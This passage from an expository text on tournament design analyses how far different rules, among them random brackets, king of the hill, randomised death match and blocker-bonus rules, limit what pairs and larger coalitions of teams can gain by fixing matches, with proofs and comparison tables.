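With m teams, the rule gives an undefeated team only a 2/m chance of the title, or 12.5% when there are 16 teams. A strategyproof voting rule can likewise guarantee a Condorcet winner at most a 2/m chance when there are m candidates.

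Altman and Kleinberg proved that no rule can guarantee more if it must prevent coalitions of three from gaining. As in the earlier proofs for voting rules, we can assume that the rule treats all teams alike. Suppose each team beats every team ranked below it, and let x, y and z be three neighbours in the ranking, from highest to lowest.

1. If x loses to z on purpose, the three form a cycle and have identical records against everyone else. The rule must give them equal chances.
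2. The deal cannot change the joint chance of x and z, or the joint chance of all three. It therefore cannot change y's chance either.
3. After the deal, x and z each have the same chance as y, so before it their joint chance was twice y's. This puts y's original chance exactly halfway between those of x and z.

The same is true of any three neighbours, so the chances rise in equal steps from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The average chance is at most 1/m, and it lies halfway between the lowest and the highest. The undefeated team at the top therefore has at most twice the average chance, so at most 2/m.

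### Better guarantees against pairs

If only pairs can fix matches, this argument no longer applies, but the three-team cycle still limits the chance of winning that a rule can guarantee an undefeated team. Suppose a rule always gives an undefeated team at least a chance α of the title. In the cycle, any pair can create an undefeated team, so under a 2-SNM rule each pair must already have a joint chance of at least α. Adding the three joint chances counts each team twice, so the sum is at most 2 and α is at most 2/3.

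Altman and Kleinberg used linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to calculate the highest possible guarantee for small tournaments. The unknowns are the teams' chances of winning each type of tournament. One of the constraints is that a pair's joint chance of winning must stay the same when the result of their match changes. They also considered rules that sometimes name no winner.

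| Type of 2-SNM rule | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May withhold the title | 66.7% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| May withhold the title, monotone | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Always awards the title | 66.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Always awards the title, monotone | 66.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| Always awards the title, monotone, and never to a team that loses every match | 66.7% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
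| Random-pair rule | 66.7% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 33.3% |

With five or six teams, the best rules do clearly better than the random-pair rule, even under the strictest conditions in the table. With six teams, they can give an undefeated team a 50% chance of winning, compared with 33.3% under the random-pair rule. The best guarantees also don't appear to fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of teams, but six teams are too few to show what happens in large tournaments.

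### How withholding the title helps

An example with four teams shows why withholding the title can help. Suppose each of w, x, y and z beats every team listed after it, and the rule always awards the title.

- If w loses to y on purpose, the top three form a cycle, and each has a chance of at most 1/3. The joint chance of w and y is therefore at most 2/3, and it must have been the same before the deal.
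- This leaves x and z with a joint chance of at least 1/3.
- If x now loses to z on purpose while w stays undefeated, x, y and z form a cycle below w. Because x and z still have a joint chance of at least 1/3, each of the three must have at least 1/6. Together they have at least 1/2, which leaves at most 1/2 for w.

If the rule can withhold the title, the chance that w and y do not have need not go to x and z. Altman and Kleinberg's rule for four teams uses this freedom to guarantee an undefeated team a 2/3 chance:

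- If there is an undefeated team, it wins with probability 2/3, and otherwise nobody wins.
- If three teams form a cycle at the top, each wins with probability 1/3.
- In the remaining case, the rule uses the caterpillar chances from the earlier table.

In that table, a and b have a combined 5/12 + 1/4 = 2/3 chance of winning. If a loses to b on purpose, b is undefeated and also has a 2/3 chance of winning, so the pair gains nothing.

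Leaving a title vacant a third of the time would be strange when one team has won every match. The rule makes more sense for prize money, which the organisers can divide in proportion to each team's chance of winning the title. An undefeated team then receives two-thirds of the money, and the organisers keep the rest.

When the title is always awarded, the limit of 1/2 applies only with four teams. With five or more, other teams can take some of the chance of winning that would otherwise go to x and z, which allows the higher guarantees in the table.

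For large tournaments, the best possible guarantee against pairs is still unknown. It is at least 2/m, which the random-pair rule achieves. For any number of teams above six, it is at most 65.5%, because we could turn a rule with a higher guarantee into one for six teams by adding dummy teams that lose every match and withholding the title whenever a dummy wins. With 100 teams, the best guarantee is therefore between 2% and 65.5%. According to Schneider and colleagues, Altman and Kleinberg conjectured that rules can do much better than 2/m.

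This gap still appears to be open. Ding, Li and Wang (2026), in *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, review the field as of September 2026 and mention no progress on it. Later researchers have mostly studied Condorcet-consistent rules that limit how much a coalition can gain instead.

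## Tournaments that always crown an undefeated team

A tournament rule under which no pair of teams can gain by fixing a match can guarantee an undefeated team at most a 2/3 chance of the title. Schneider and colleagues instead require that the rule always give an undefeated team the title, and then ask how far it can limit what a pair gains by fixing a match.

They think this suits sport better than elections. Everyone sees the matches in a sports competition and knows when a team has won them all. In an election, the pairwise majorities are only implicit in the ballots, and perhaps nobody works them out. This argument is about what the public would notice, not who deserves to win. It is weaker for elections with ranked ballots, because anyone with the ballot data can work out the pairwise results, as in Burlington.

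A rule is 2-SNM-α if fixing the match between two teams can never raise their combined chance of winning the title by more than α. If the title is worth £1 million and α is 1/3, fixing the match is worth at most about £333,000 to the pair. A lower α leaves less money for bribes and makes match-fixing easier to deter.

### Why a pair can always gain a third

In the three-team cycle from the previous section, some pair has a joint chance of winning of at most 2/3 and can raise it to 1 by making one of its teams undefeated, so α is at least 1/3. A rule can reach 1/3 only if every pair in the cycle already has a joint chance of at least 2/3, which requires each of the three teams to have exactly a 1/3 chance and no other team to have any.

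### Random single-elimination brackets

An ordinary knockout with a random draw achieves this bound:

1. If the number of teams is not a power of 2, add dummy teams that lose to every real team until it is.
2. Put all the teams in random places in the bracket.
3. Play each round and eliminate the losers until one team remains.

An undefeated team wins whatever the draw, and the rule is monotone, like any straight knockout.

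In the four-team example from the previous section, a beats b and d, b beats c and d, c beats a, and d beats c. There are three possible draws:

| Semi-finals | Champion | Champion if d loses to c on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d | a | c |
| a–c and b–d | b | b |
| a–d and b–c | a | a |

If all teams play honestly, c and d never win the title. The deal makes c the champion in the first draw and changes nothing in the other two, so it raises the pair's joint chance from zero to 1/3.

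Schneider and colleagues prove that no pair can gain more than this. Suppose x would beat y but considers losing to y on purpose. Doing so has no effect unless the two teams meet, and it cannot help the pair if x would win the title anyway. So the pair can gain only in a "bad" draw, in which x meets and beats y but then fails to win the title. They match each bad draw with two good ones, so at most a third of all draws are bad.

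In a bad draw, at least one team that x could meet after y is able to beat x. Let z be the last such team on x's route to the title. By the time x and y meet, each has won a section of the bracket, and z has won a section of the same size. We can make two good draws by swapping sections:

- Swap y's section with z's. Now x meets z in the round where it used to meet y, and loses. The match between x and y never takes place.
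- Swap x's section with z's. Now y meets z in that round. If x and y still meet, they do so in the round where x used to face z. Since x beats every possible opponent after that, it wins the title.

In the four-team example, x is d, y is c and z is a. The first draw in the table is bad, and the two swaps produce the other two draws.

Different bad draws must also never lead to the same good draw. After the first swap, z is the first opponent who beats x, so we can identify the sections and swap them back. The second swap is harder to reverse, because y may already have met other teams that could beat x. We therefore replace each of these teams, and the part of the bracket it came through, with an opponent that x beat in the same round, which makes z easy to identify again. The two kinds of good draw also cannot coincide, because z is due to meet x before it meets y in one kind, and y before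 x in the other.

### Formats that pairs can exploit more

Many leagues use the Copeland rule, which gives the title to the team with the most wins. Under it, a pair's gain can approach 1, the worst possible value. Suppose 21 teams stand in a circle and each beats the next ten. Every team has ten wins, and however the rule breaks the tie, some pair of neighbours has a joint chance of at most 2/21. If the first of them loses to the second on purpose, the second has 11 wins and wins the title, so the pair gains at least 19/21, or about 90 percentage points. With m teams, the gain can be at least 1 − 2/m if m is odd and 1 − 2/(m − 1) if m is even.

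A 21-way tie is unlikely, but teams can still gain a lot from a deal when the tie is smaller. If two teams tie for first place and the organisers draw lots, a lower-placed team that beat one of them could have doubled that team's chance of the title by losing to it.

The random-pair rule uses the same scores but avoids this problem because each win adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning the title, whereas under the Copeland rule one extra win can decide it.

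Three other Condorcet-consistent rules do badly on the earlier ten-team example, in which one team loses only to a rival that loses to everyone else. Schneider and colleagues call the two teams superman and kryptonite. The remaining teams have a fixed order, and each beats those below it. If kryptonite loses to superman on purpose, superman is certain to win. With m teams, this deal raises the pair's combined chance of winning by 1 − 2/m under the top-cycle rule.

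The removal rule eliminates teams at random until one of those left beats all the others. The result depends on the order of removal:

- If all the other teams go before superman and kryptonite, kryptonite wins. This happens with probability 2/(m(m − 1)).
- Otherwise, superman wins if kryptonite goes first, and one of the other teams wins if superman goes first. These two cases are equally likely.

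Together, the pair has a chance of 1/2 + 1/(m(m − 1)), so the deal adds 1/2 − 1/(m(m − 1)).

The caterpillar rule puts the teams in a random order, and the winner of each match plays the next team. Superman wins if it comes after kryptonite, unless they are the first two teams and so play each other, so its chance of winning is 1/2 − 1/(m(m − 1)). Kryptonite wins only if it comes last, with probability 1/m. The deal adds 1/2 − (m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) to their combined chance of winning.

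With 16 teams, the pair gains 49.6 percentage points under the removal rule and 44.2 under the caterpillar rule. Both figures approach 50 as the number of teams grows.

### Ruling out covered teams

A random bracket can still choose a questionable champion when no team is undefeated. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, note that one bad result can eliminate a strong team. Spain won the 2010 World Cup after losing its first match to Switzerland, which did not get past the group stage. In a straight knockout, that loss would have eliminated Spain.

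They propose a higher standard based on covering. One team covers another if it beats that team and also beats everyone that team beats. It is hard to argue that a covered team is better than the one that covers it, but a covered team can win a random bracket. Suppose eight teams have these results:

- Team a beats only b, c and e.
- Team h beats only a, b, c and e, so it covers a.
- Team c beats d, and e beats f and g.

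If the first round is a–b, c–d, e–f and g–h, then h loses to g, and a wins the title by beating b, c and e in turn.

Schvartzman and colleagues designed a rule, randomised king of the hill, that never chooses a covered team:

1. If one of the remaining teams beats all the others, it wins the title.
2. Otherwise, draw a remaining team at random, called the prince. Remove the prince and every team it beats.
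3. Repeat with the teams that are left.

A covered team cannot win. Suppose x covers y. While x remains, y cannot win, because it loses to x. Nor can y outlast x. If x is the prince, y is eliminated with it, and if another prince beats x, that prince also beats y, because x beats every team y beats.

A pair can gain at most 1/3 under this rule too. Consider the group made up of two teams, u and v, and every team that beats at least one of them. A prince from outside the group loses to both u and v, so it removes neither. The first prince drawn from the group is equally likely to be any of its remaining members.

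- If only u and v remain in the group, the winner of their match beats everyone left, so the pair wins the title either way.
- If at least three members remain and the prince is neither u nor v, it eliminates at least one of them. Their match then has no effect.
- If at least three members remain and the prince is u, the pair does at least as well if v beats u. If the prince is v, it does at least as well if u beats v.

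A deal must choose one result for the match, so it can help in at most one of three or more equally likely cases.

Schvartzman and colleagues also show that a team has a chance of winning if and only if it is in the Banks set. A team is in this set if it beats every other team in some group that contains no cycles, and no team outside the group beats all of its members. The set contains only uncovered teams, but may not contain all of them.

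The higher standard still allows some strange champions. Kryptonite is uncovered, because no other team beats superman. With 16 teams, superman is the first prince with probability 1/16. When that happens, superman is eliminated along with every other team except kryptonite, which becomes champion with one win and 14 losses. Kryptonite can never win a random bracket in this case.

### Randomised death match

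Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, found another rule that achieves 1/3, called randomised death match. It draws two of the remaining teams at random, eliminates the loser of their match, and repeats until one team is left. It differs from the caterpillar rule only in that the winner of a match does not automatically play the next one.

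The proof looks at one draw at a time. Consider again a pair, u and v, and count the remaining teams that beat exactly one of them:

- If there are none, u and v have identical results against everyone else. By symmetry, their joint chance is the same whichever of them wins their match.
- If there is exactly one, w, suppose it beats u but not v. If the draw is w against u, then u is out before it can play v. If the draw is w against v, then w is out, and u and v have identical results against everyone left.
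- If there are two or more, each of them eliminates u or v if the draw pairs it with the one it beats.

So unless a deal is already useless, at least two possible draws make it useless, and only one pairs u with v. All draws are equally likely, and the remaining draws leave a similar position with fewer teams. The match between u and v therefore affects the outcome at most a third of the time. Ding and Weinberg use the same method to give a new proof for random brackets.

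The table compares the rules in a superman tournament with 16 teams:

| Rule | Superman's chance | Kryptonite's chance | Pair's gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 6.3% | 6.3% | 87.5 |
| Copeland, with ties broken by lot | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0 |
| Removal | 49.6% | 0.8% | 49.6 |
| Caterpillar | 49.6% | 6.3% | 44.2 |
| Death match | 87.5% | 0.8% | 11.7 |
| Random bracket | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7 |
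| King of the hill | 87.5% | 6.3% | 6.3 |

The last three rules have the same worst case of 1/3, but they reach it in other tournaments. Death match can also choose a covered team. In the earlier four-team example, d wins with probability 1/18 even though b covers it.

*On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) introduces a fourth monotone rule that achieves 1/3. When the tournament is close to having an undefeated team, the rule gives most of the chance of winning to a few important teams. The choice among these rules may depend on other considerations, such as larger coalitions or how much a pair can multiply its chance of winning. Ding and colleagues prove that death match has the best possible guarantee on this last measure, while random brackets have no such guarantee.

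### When nobody knows the results in advance

The analysis so far assumes that teams know how every match would end. Uncertainty about the results cannot make a rule more manipulable. As Schneider and colleagues show, a pair's expected gain under uncertainty is an average of its gains over all the possible sets of results. If none of these gains exceeds α, their average cannot either. This holds even if the results are correlated, for example because a team having a good day may win all its matches.

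Uncertainty can reduce the gain a great deal. Ding and Weinberg assume that results are independent and that no team has more than a 1/2 + ε chance of winning any match. Under a random bracket or death match, a pair can then gain at most

ε/3 + 2ε²/3 = 1/3 × (1/2 + ε) × 2ε.

Each factor has a simple explanation:

- The pair's match takes place while it still matters at most 1/3 of the time.
- The team that loses on purpose would otherwise have won with probability at most 1/2 + ε. If it would have lost anyway, the deal changes nothing.
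- Whichever team goes through faces the same later opponents. Replacing one team with the other raises the chance of beating them all by at most 2ε.

The three-team cycle shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule has a better guarantee.

| Highest chance any team has of winning a match | Most a pair can gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 9.3 |
| 80% | 16.0 |
| 90% | 24.0 |
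| 100% | 33.3 |

The guarantee depends on the most one-sided match, so a single team that is certain to lose brings the bound back to 1/3, although the actual gain may be much smaller. Ding and Weinberg left open whether king of the hill achieves the same bound. Their argument works only if each team plays at most one match per round, but in king of the hill a prince plays all the other teams in the same round.

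### Publishing the bracket late

Schneider and colleagues suggest that organisers publish the exact bracket as late as possible. In the four-team example, the deal between c and d adds 1/3 to their joint chance of winning if they make it before the draw, and 1 if they already know that the semi-finals are a–b and c–d. Knowing the bracket can therefore make a deal up to three times as valuable, and a late draw leaves the teams less time to arrange it.

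The delay is inconvenient for athletes and fans and may reduce ticket sales. It is more practical for events such as Olympic taekwondo, where the whole competition takes place in one day at one venue.

But a late draw does not remove the incentive. By the time c and d play, they know whom they are playing, and they could make a deal before the draw that applies only if the draw makes fixing the match worthwhile. Drawing late helps only if deals take time to organise. Organisers could hide more information by drawing new pairs after each round. Teams in the early rounds would then have to decide whether to fix a match without knowing the winner's next opponent. Ding and Weinberg point out that redrawing gives every team the same chance of the title as a complete bracket drawn at the start.

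Even the best rule may need heavy penalties to deter match-fixing. An Olympic gold medal can make a career, and Schneider and colleagues think that punishments may have to be roughly as large as that benefit. If a title is worth £1 million and officials catch one fix in ten, the penalty for a deal that adds 1/3 to the pair's chance of winning would have to exceed £3.3 million. No format can remove the incentive to fix matches for betting profits.

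### Several prizes

Most competitions also reward teams that do not finish first. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) considers rules that rank all the teams and pay a prize for each place, with higher places paying at least as much as lower ones. A sponsor with two teams in an esports competition may care only about their total winnings.

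They extend king of the hill to produce a full ranking:

1. Draw a team at random.
2. Put every team that beat it above it, and every team that lost to it below it.
3. Repeat the process separately within the upper and lower groups until the ranking is complete.

This rule always ranks a team above any team it covers. For any prizes between 0 and 1, a pair of teams can raise its expected total winnings by at most 1/3. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less, since 1/3 is already the lowest possible bound when only the winner gets a prize.

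If the prizes fall by the same amount from each place to the next, down to zero for last place, no coalition of any size can gain. This is because, in a tournament of m teams, a team with w wins finishes in place m − w on average. In a three-team cycle, for example, each team has one win and an average place of 2. A team's expected winnings are therefore w/(m − 1) times the first prize. Fixing matches within a coalition does not change its total wins, and losing to outsiders can only lower them. If each prize differs from the even scale by at most δ, a coalition of k teams can gain at most 2kδ.

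An undefeated team still always finishes first, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent and coalitions cannot manipulate it. But first place is worth less. With evenly spaced prizes, the winner receives only 2/m of the total prize money, or 12.5% with 16 teams, which equals an undefeated team's chance of winning the title under the random-pair rule.

Many real rewards are far from evenly spaced. Dale and colleagues give the example of the English Premier League, where the top four clubs qualify for the Champions League and the bottom three drop to a lower division. Fourth place can be worth much more than fifth, while the difference between tenth and eleventh may be small. With rewards like these, a pair of teams may again have something to gain.

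## Larger coalitions and partly selfish teams

Under some rules, two teams can gain at most 1/3 by fixing their match, but larger groups may also work together. *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match* (Dinev and Weinberg, 2023) gives the example of a company that sponsors several teams in one esports competition. By contrast, two unrelated teams may struggle to make even a profitable deal, because the team that loses on purpose must trust the other to pay.

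### What a coalition can always gain

Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, some coalition of k teams can gain at least

(k − 1)/(2k − 1).

Schneider and colleagues prove this with 2k − 1 teams in a circle, each of which beats the next k − 1. Each team loses only to the k − 1 teams before it, so a coalition of that team and the teams that beat it can make it undefeated. There are 2k − 1 such coalitions and each team belongs to k of them, so the coalitions' joint chances of winning add up to k. At least one coalition therefore has a joint chance of k/(2k − 1) or less, which it can raise to 1.

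For k = 2 this is the three-team cycle, with a gain of 1/3. The bound is 2/5 for k = 3 and 3/7 for k = 4, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule achieves this bound for every k, although their simulations showed that none of the formats they had studied did.

### Why one half is too low for large coalitions

Schvartzman and colleagues refuted the conjecture by proving that no Condorcet-consistent rule can limit the gain of every coalition of up to 939 teams to 1/2, which is slightly above the conjectured limit.

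Their proof draws the champion by a maximal lottery like the one described earlier, except that match results decide the underlying game instead of a randomly drawn voter. Every tournament has exactly one such lottery. For every team i, the resulting chances satisfy

(total chance of the teams that beat i) + 1/2 × (chance of i) ≥ 1/2.

Now suppose some rule limits every coalition, however large, to a gain of 1/2. The maximal lottery must then do the same, for the following reasons:

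1. Take a small tournament and replace each team with a large group of copies. The copies have the original team's results against other groups, and within a group they stand in a circle like the one above.
2. To make a copy of team i undefeated, a coalition needs about half of i's copies and all the copies of the teams that beat i.
3. This coalition must already have a joint chance of at least 1/2, even if we choose a half of i's group that has no more than half of the group's chance.
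4. The total chances of the groups therefore almost satisfy the condition above. As we add copies, they approach the chances under the maximal lottery.

But the maximal lottery allows a larger gain in some small tournaments. In this one, x, y and z form a coalition:

| Team | Beats | Chance | Chance if x loses to z on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y, z, b, c | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y | z, a, c | 1/9 | 1/3 |
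| z | a, b | 0 | 1/3 |
| a | x | 1/3 | 0 |
| b | y, a | 1/9 | 0 |
| c | z, a, b | 1/9 | 0 |

The deal puts x, y and z in a cycle, and each outsider beats only one of them. Their joint chance of winning rises by 5/9, from 4/9 to 1. Schvartzman and colleagues calculate that 313 copies of each of the six teams are enough for a contradiction, which makes 1,878 teams in total and 939 in the coalition.

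They did not try to find the smallest such coalition, and they acknowledge that 939 teams will not fix a real competition together. Their computer searches with up to seven teams found several rules that seemed to limit every coalition to 1/2. The original conjecture may therefore still hold for small coalitions, including those of three teams.

### A limit for coalitions of every size

Schvartzman and colleagues also used the maximal lottery to build a rule under which any coalition can gain at most 2/3. An undefeated team always wins. If there is none, the rule uses the maximal lottery with probability 2/3 and picks a team uniformly at random with probability 1/3.

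- A coalition that can make a team undefeated must include every team that beats it. By the condition above, it has a joint chance of at least 1/2 under the maximal lottery, and so at least 1/3 under the mixed rule. It can gain at most 2/3.
- Any other deal has no effect on the equal draw. It can matter only when the rule uses the maximal lottery, which happens 2/3 of the time.

This was the first rule to keep the gain below 1 for coalitions of every size, but it would be hard to use in practice because it has no simple format and the organisers would have to solve a linear program to find each team's chance of winning. It is also not monotone. In one example, a team acting alone raises its chance of winning under the maximal lottery from 20% to 33% by deliberately losing a match.

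The best possible limit for all coalition sizes is somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

### Coalitions of three

For coalitions of three teams, the circle argument shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule can have a limit below 2/5. Randomised death match repeatedly draws two teams and eliminates the loser. Dinev and Weinberg found that its exact limit is 31/60, or 51.7%.

Their worst case has five teams. The coalition is u, v and w, where u beats v and w, and v beats w. The outsiders, a and b, both beat u and v but lose to w, and a beats b. The first match has these possible results:

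| Eliminated first | Probability | Coalition's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| v | 3/10 | 2/3 |
| u | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| w | 2/10 | 0 |
| a or b | 3/10 | 1/2 |

The coalition's joint chance is therefore 29/60. If u and v both lose to w on purpose, w is undefeated and certain to win.

To show that no tournament is worse, suppose the largest possible gain is g, and the coalition's members lose j matches to outsiders. The first draw can affect the coalition in three ways:

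- In j of the possible draws, an outsider eliminates a member. The remaining pair can gain at most 1/3.
- In three draws, two members meet. Dinev and Weinberg show that these draws contribute at most 7/3 in total.
- Every other draw leaves the coalition intact in a smaller tournament, where it can gain at most g.

So (j + 3)g is at most (j + 7)/3, which means g is at most 1/2 when j is 5 or more. Dinev and Weinberg check the remaining cases by hand.

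They also consider an owner who enters many copies of one team, or a proposer who submits many near-identical proposals to a vote that uses pairwise majorities. Under death match, results between the copies don't affect their joint chance of winning. If the original team loses to at least one other team, this chance falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. The copies soon eliminate the teams they can beat, which leaves nobody to eliminate the teams that beat them.

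Mikšaník and colleagues lowered the limit for three teams to exactly 1/2 with their rule from the previous section, which favours teams who could help make someone undefeated. A team with one loss forms a pair with the team that beat it, and a team with two losses forms a trio with the two teams that beat it. With six or more teams, the rule works as follows:

- An undefeated team wins.
- If there are two or three pairs, they always contain three teams in total, and each of these has a 1/3 chance.
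- If there is one pair, both its members have a 1/3 chance. Any other team in a trio has 1/9, and the remaining teams share what is left equally.
- If there are trios but no pairs, every team in a trio has a 1/6 chance, and the remaining teams share what is left equally.
- If every team has at least three losses, all have the same chance.

Any three teams that can make one of their members undefeated therefore already win with a joint probability of at least 1/2, so making that member undefeated gains them at most 1/2. Mikšaník and colleagues prove that no other deal among three teams gains more than 1/2.

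The best limit for three teams is thus between 40% and 50%. Mikšaník and colleagues show that a rule for only 25 teams could narrow this range if it had a limit of 40% and always chose its champion from the top cycle. Organisers of a larger competition could then divide the teams into 25 random groups, draw a finalist from each group's top cycle, and apply the rule to the finalists. Three colluding teams would rarely share a group, so they could gain at most 49.6%.

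### Brackets with larger matches

Ordinary random brackets offer little protection against large coalitions. Suppose seven of eight teams collude against the earlier superman, which loses only to kryptonite. If they play honestly, superman wins the title unless it meets kryptonite in the first round, so the coalition has a 1/7 chance of winning. If they throw their matches against kryptonite, the coalition is certain to win, a gain of 6/7. Under king of the hill, the same coalition can gain 3/4. Under both rules, the possible gain approaches 1 as the coalition grows.

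Mikšaník and colleagues studied brackets in which d teams meet at a time. If one of the d teams beats all the others, it goes through, and otherwise the organisers draw one of them by lot. With d at least as large as k, the most a coalition can gain is

1 − 2d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1)/d^(k + 1).

For example, suppose three teams collude in a bracket with five-way matches. With probability at least 48%, they start in different fifths of the bracket and can meet only in the final. A deal there matters only if at least two of them are among the five finalists. In that case they already have at least a 2/5 chance of winning the draw by lot, so they gain at most 3/5. Even if they gain 1 in all other brackets, their overall gain is at most 0.48 × 3/5 + 0.52 = 80.8%.

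This limit is much weaker than the 50% limit above, but it comes from a simple monotone format. Similar brackets work for larger coalitions. For example, seven-way matches limit a coalition of four teams to 90%, however many teams take part. The calculation is very pessimistic, so the true limits may be lower, but Mikšaník and colleagues conjecture that they are always above 50%.

### Teams that partly care about themselves

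All these limits assume that a coalition's members care only about their joint chance of winning. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue, 2024) instead assumes that a team loses on purpose only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the team's own loss. In the earlier bribery example, one team gave up 10 percentage points and its opponent gained 30. The joint gain of 20 points is twice the first team's loss, so the teams would make this deal only if λ were below 2.

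We can call a rule safe at λ if it never gives a pair a reason to make such a deal. The two standards for match-fixing from earlier are the extreme cases:

- At λ = 0, any joint gain is enough, so a safe rule must meet the stronger standard.
- At λ = ∞, no team accepts any loss, so a safe rule need only prevent deals that help one team without hurting the other.

A low λ is harder for a rule to achieve because it describes less selfish teams.

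No Condorcet-consistent rule is safe at a λ below 1. In the earlier three-team cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, let the teams' chances of winning be p(a), p(b) and p(c). If a loses to b on purpose, b is certain to win, so b gains 1 − p(b) and a loses p(a). A safe rule must keep b's gain to at most λ + 1 times a's loss. With the other two deals, this gives

- 1 − p(b) ≤ (λ + 1)p(a),
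- 1 − p(c) ≤ (λ + 1)p(b),
- 1 − p(a) ≤ (λ + 1)p(c).

The three chances add up to at most 1. Adding the inequalities therefore gives 2 ≤ λ + 1, so λ is at least 1.

Pennock and colleagues conjecture that a monotone, Condorcet-consistent rule can be safe at λ = 1, when teams value their own chance twice as much as their partner's. They found such rules by computer for up to six teams. In the earlier four-team example, where c is the only team to beat a, death match selects a with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. If c loses to a on purpose, the pair gains 1/3, twice the 1/6 that c gives up. Under one of the new rules, a starts with probability 4/9 and c with 1/3, so the pair would gain only 2/9, less than the 1/3 that c would give up.

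### Rewarding the team that beats the favourite

For large tournaments, all the older rules do badly on this measure, mostly because of the superman and kryptonite case. Under death match with m teams, kryptonite has so little chance of winning that the pair's joint gain is m − 2 times what kryptonite gives up. A rule that draws lots among all teams whenever nobody is undefeated gives the same ratio. Under a random bracket, kryptonite has no chance of winning and so gives up nothing, which means no finite λ is enough.

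Any rule that depends only on the teams' numbers of wins has this problem. The strongest of the other teams loses only to superman, so it has as many wins as superman and must have the same chance of winning, which is at most 1/2. Kryptonite has one win, and no team has fewer, so if extra wins never lower a team's chance, kryptonite's chance is at most 1/m. A deal then gives superman at least m/2 times what kryptonite loses, so λ must be at least m/2 − 1.

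Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, solved this by also rewarding teams for the strength of the opponents they beat. If there is no undefeated team, their rule works as follows:

1. Give a team with one loss a basic score of 1, and halve the score for each further loss.
2. Calculate each team's strength as twice its own basic score plus the basic scores of all the teams it beats.
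3. Give each team a chance of 1/14 of its strength, and divide any remaining probability equally. The strengths never add up to more than 14.

When a team beats a rival that has only one loss, the team has a strength of at least 1 and the rival has a strength of at least 2. If the team loses to the rival on purpose, it gives up at least 1/14 and the rival gains at most 12/14. The rival therefore gains at most 12 times what the team gives up, so λ = 11 is enough. In other deals, the gain is at most twice the amount given up.

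In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reduced λ to 2 by giving a bonus to any team that blocks a near-undefeated rival by being the only team to beat it. They also divide the basic score by three instead of two for each further loss. If there is one near-undefeated team, the bonus raises its blocker's chance of winning to at least 29.1%. The near-undefeated team's own chance is at least 12.6%, so it can gain at most 87.4 percentage points, three times what the blocker gives up.

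If the bonuses were too large, teams might fix matches to become blockers or to change who receives a bonus. Ding and colleagues therefore use different bonuses when there are two or three near-undefeated teams, and check every possible change of roles. They used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to help calculate the values. No λ below 2 works for this rule, but another rule might still achieve λ = 1.

The table compares the rules in a superman tournament with 16 teams. Under the win-count rule, each extra win doubles a team's chance of winning the tournament relative to the other teams.

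| Rule | Superman's chance | Kryptonite's chance | Pair's gain (percentage points) | Gain divided by kryptonite's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death match | 87.5% | 0.8% | 11.7 | 14 |
| Win count | 33.3% | 0.004% | 66.7 | 16,383 |
| Win strength | 29.9% | 8.5% | 61.6 | 7.3 |
| Blocker bonus | 44.1% | 21.0% | 35.0 | 1.7 |

The blocker bonus makes kryptonite unwilling to help superman, but it also gives a team that lost 14 of its 15 matches a 21% chance of winning the title.

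### Gains as a multiple

Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang also proposed measuring the factor by which a coalition can raise its joint chance of winning. A rule has a multiplicative limit of δ if no coalition of the given size can raise its joint chance to more than δ times its original value.

For pairs, δ is at least 3/2 because, in the three-team cycle, some pair's joint chance of winning is at most 2/3 and the pair can raise it to 1. The win-count rule has a limit of 7/2. Ding and colleagues proved that death match achieves the optimum, 3/2.

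The proof starts from the first match drawn. Suppose u beats v but considers a deal to lose to v on purpose. The deal changes the result of the first match only if that match is u against v, in which case v survives instead of u.

- If at least two other teams beat u, each of them could also eliminate u in the first match. Each of these draws is as likely as u against v and leaves v with the same chance as the deal does. The deal therefore adds at most half of what the pair already has from these draws.
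- If only one other team beats u, eliminating that team makes u undefeated. The pair's chance is then already 1, which leaves enough room for the gain from the deal.

The same argument applies after each elimination.

A guarantee for λ implies the other two kinds, as Ding and colleagues show for coalitions of any size. A team can lose at most its original chance of winning, so a coalition's joint gain is at most λ times its original chance, which gives δ = 1 + λ. Since the final chance is at most 1, a coalition that can multiply its chance by at most δ can gain at most 1 − 1/δ. For example, λ = 2 implies δ = 3 and a maximum gain of 2/3. With δ = 3/2, the maximum gain is 1/3, so death match's limit on the ordinary measure follows from its multiplicative limit.

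The reverse does not hold. Random brackets limit a pair's gain to 1/3, but a pair can still raise its chance of winning from zero. Death match has the best possible δ, but the λ it needs grows with the number of teams.

### Bribes and shared ownership

If one company owns both teams, it may care only about their combined chance of winning, in which case λ is zero. No Condorcet-consistent rule is safe against such an owner. The ordinary gain in percentage points is the most useful measure here because it shows what a deal is worth in prize money. A rule designed for λ = 2 may be a poor choice for this case. In the table above, a common owner gains 35 percentage points under the blocker bonus and 11.7 under death match. If the owner has three or more teams, the limits for larger coalitions also matter.

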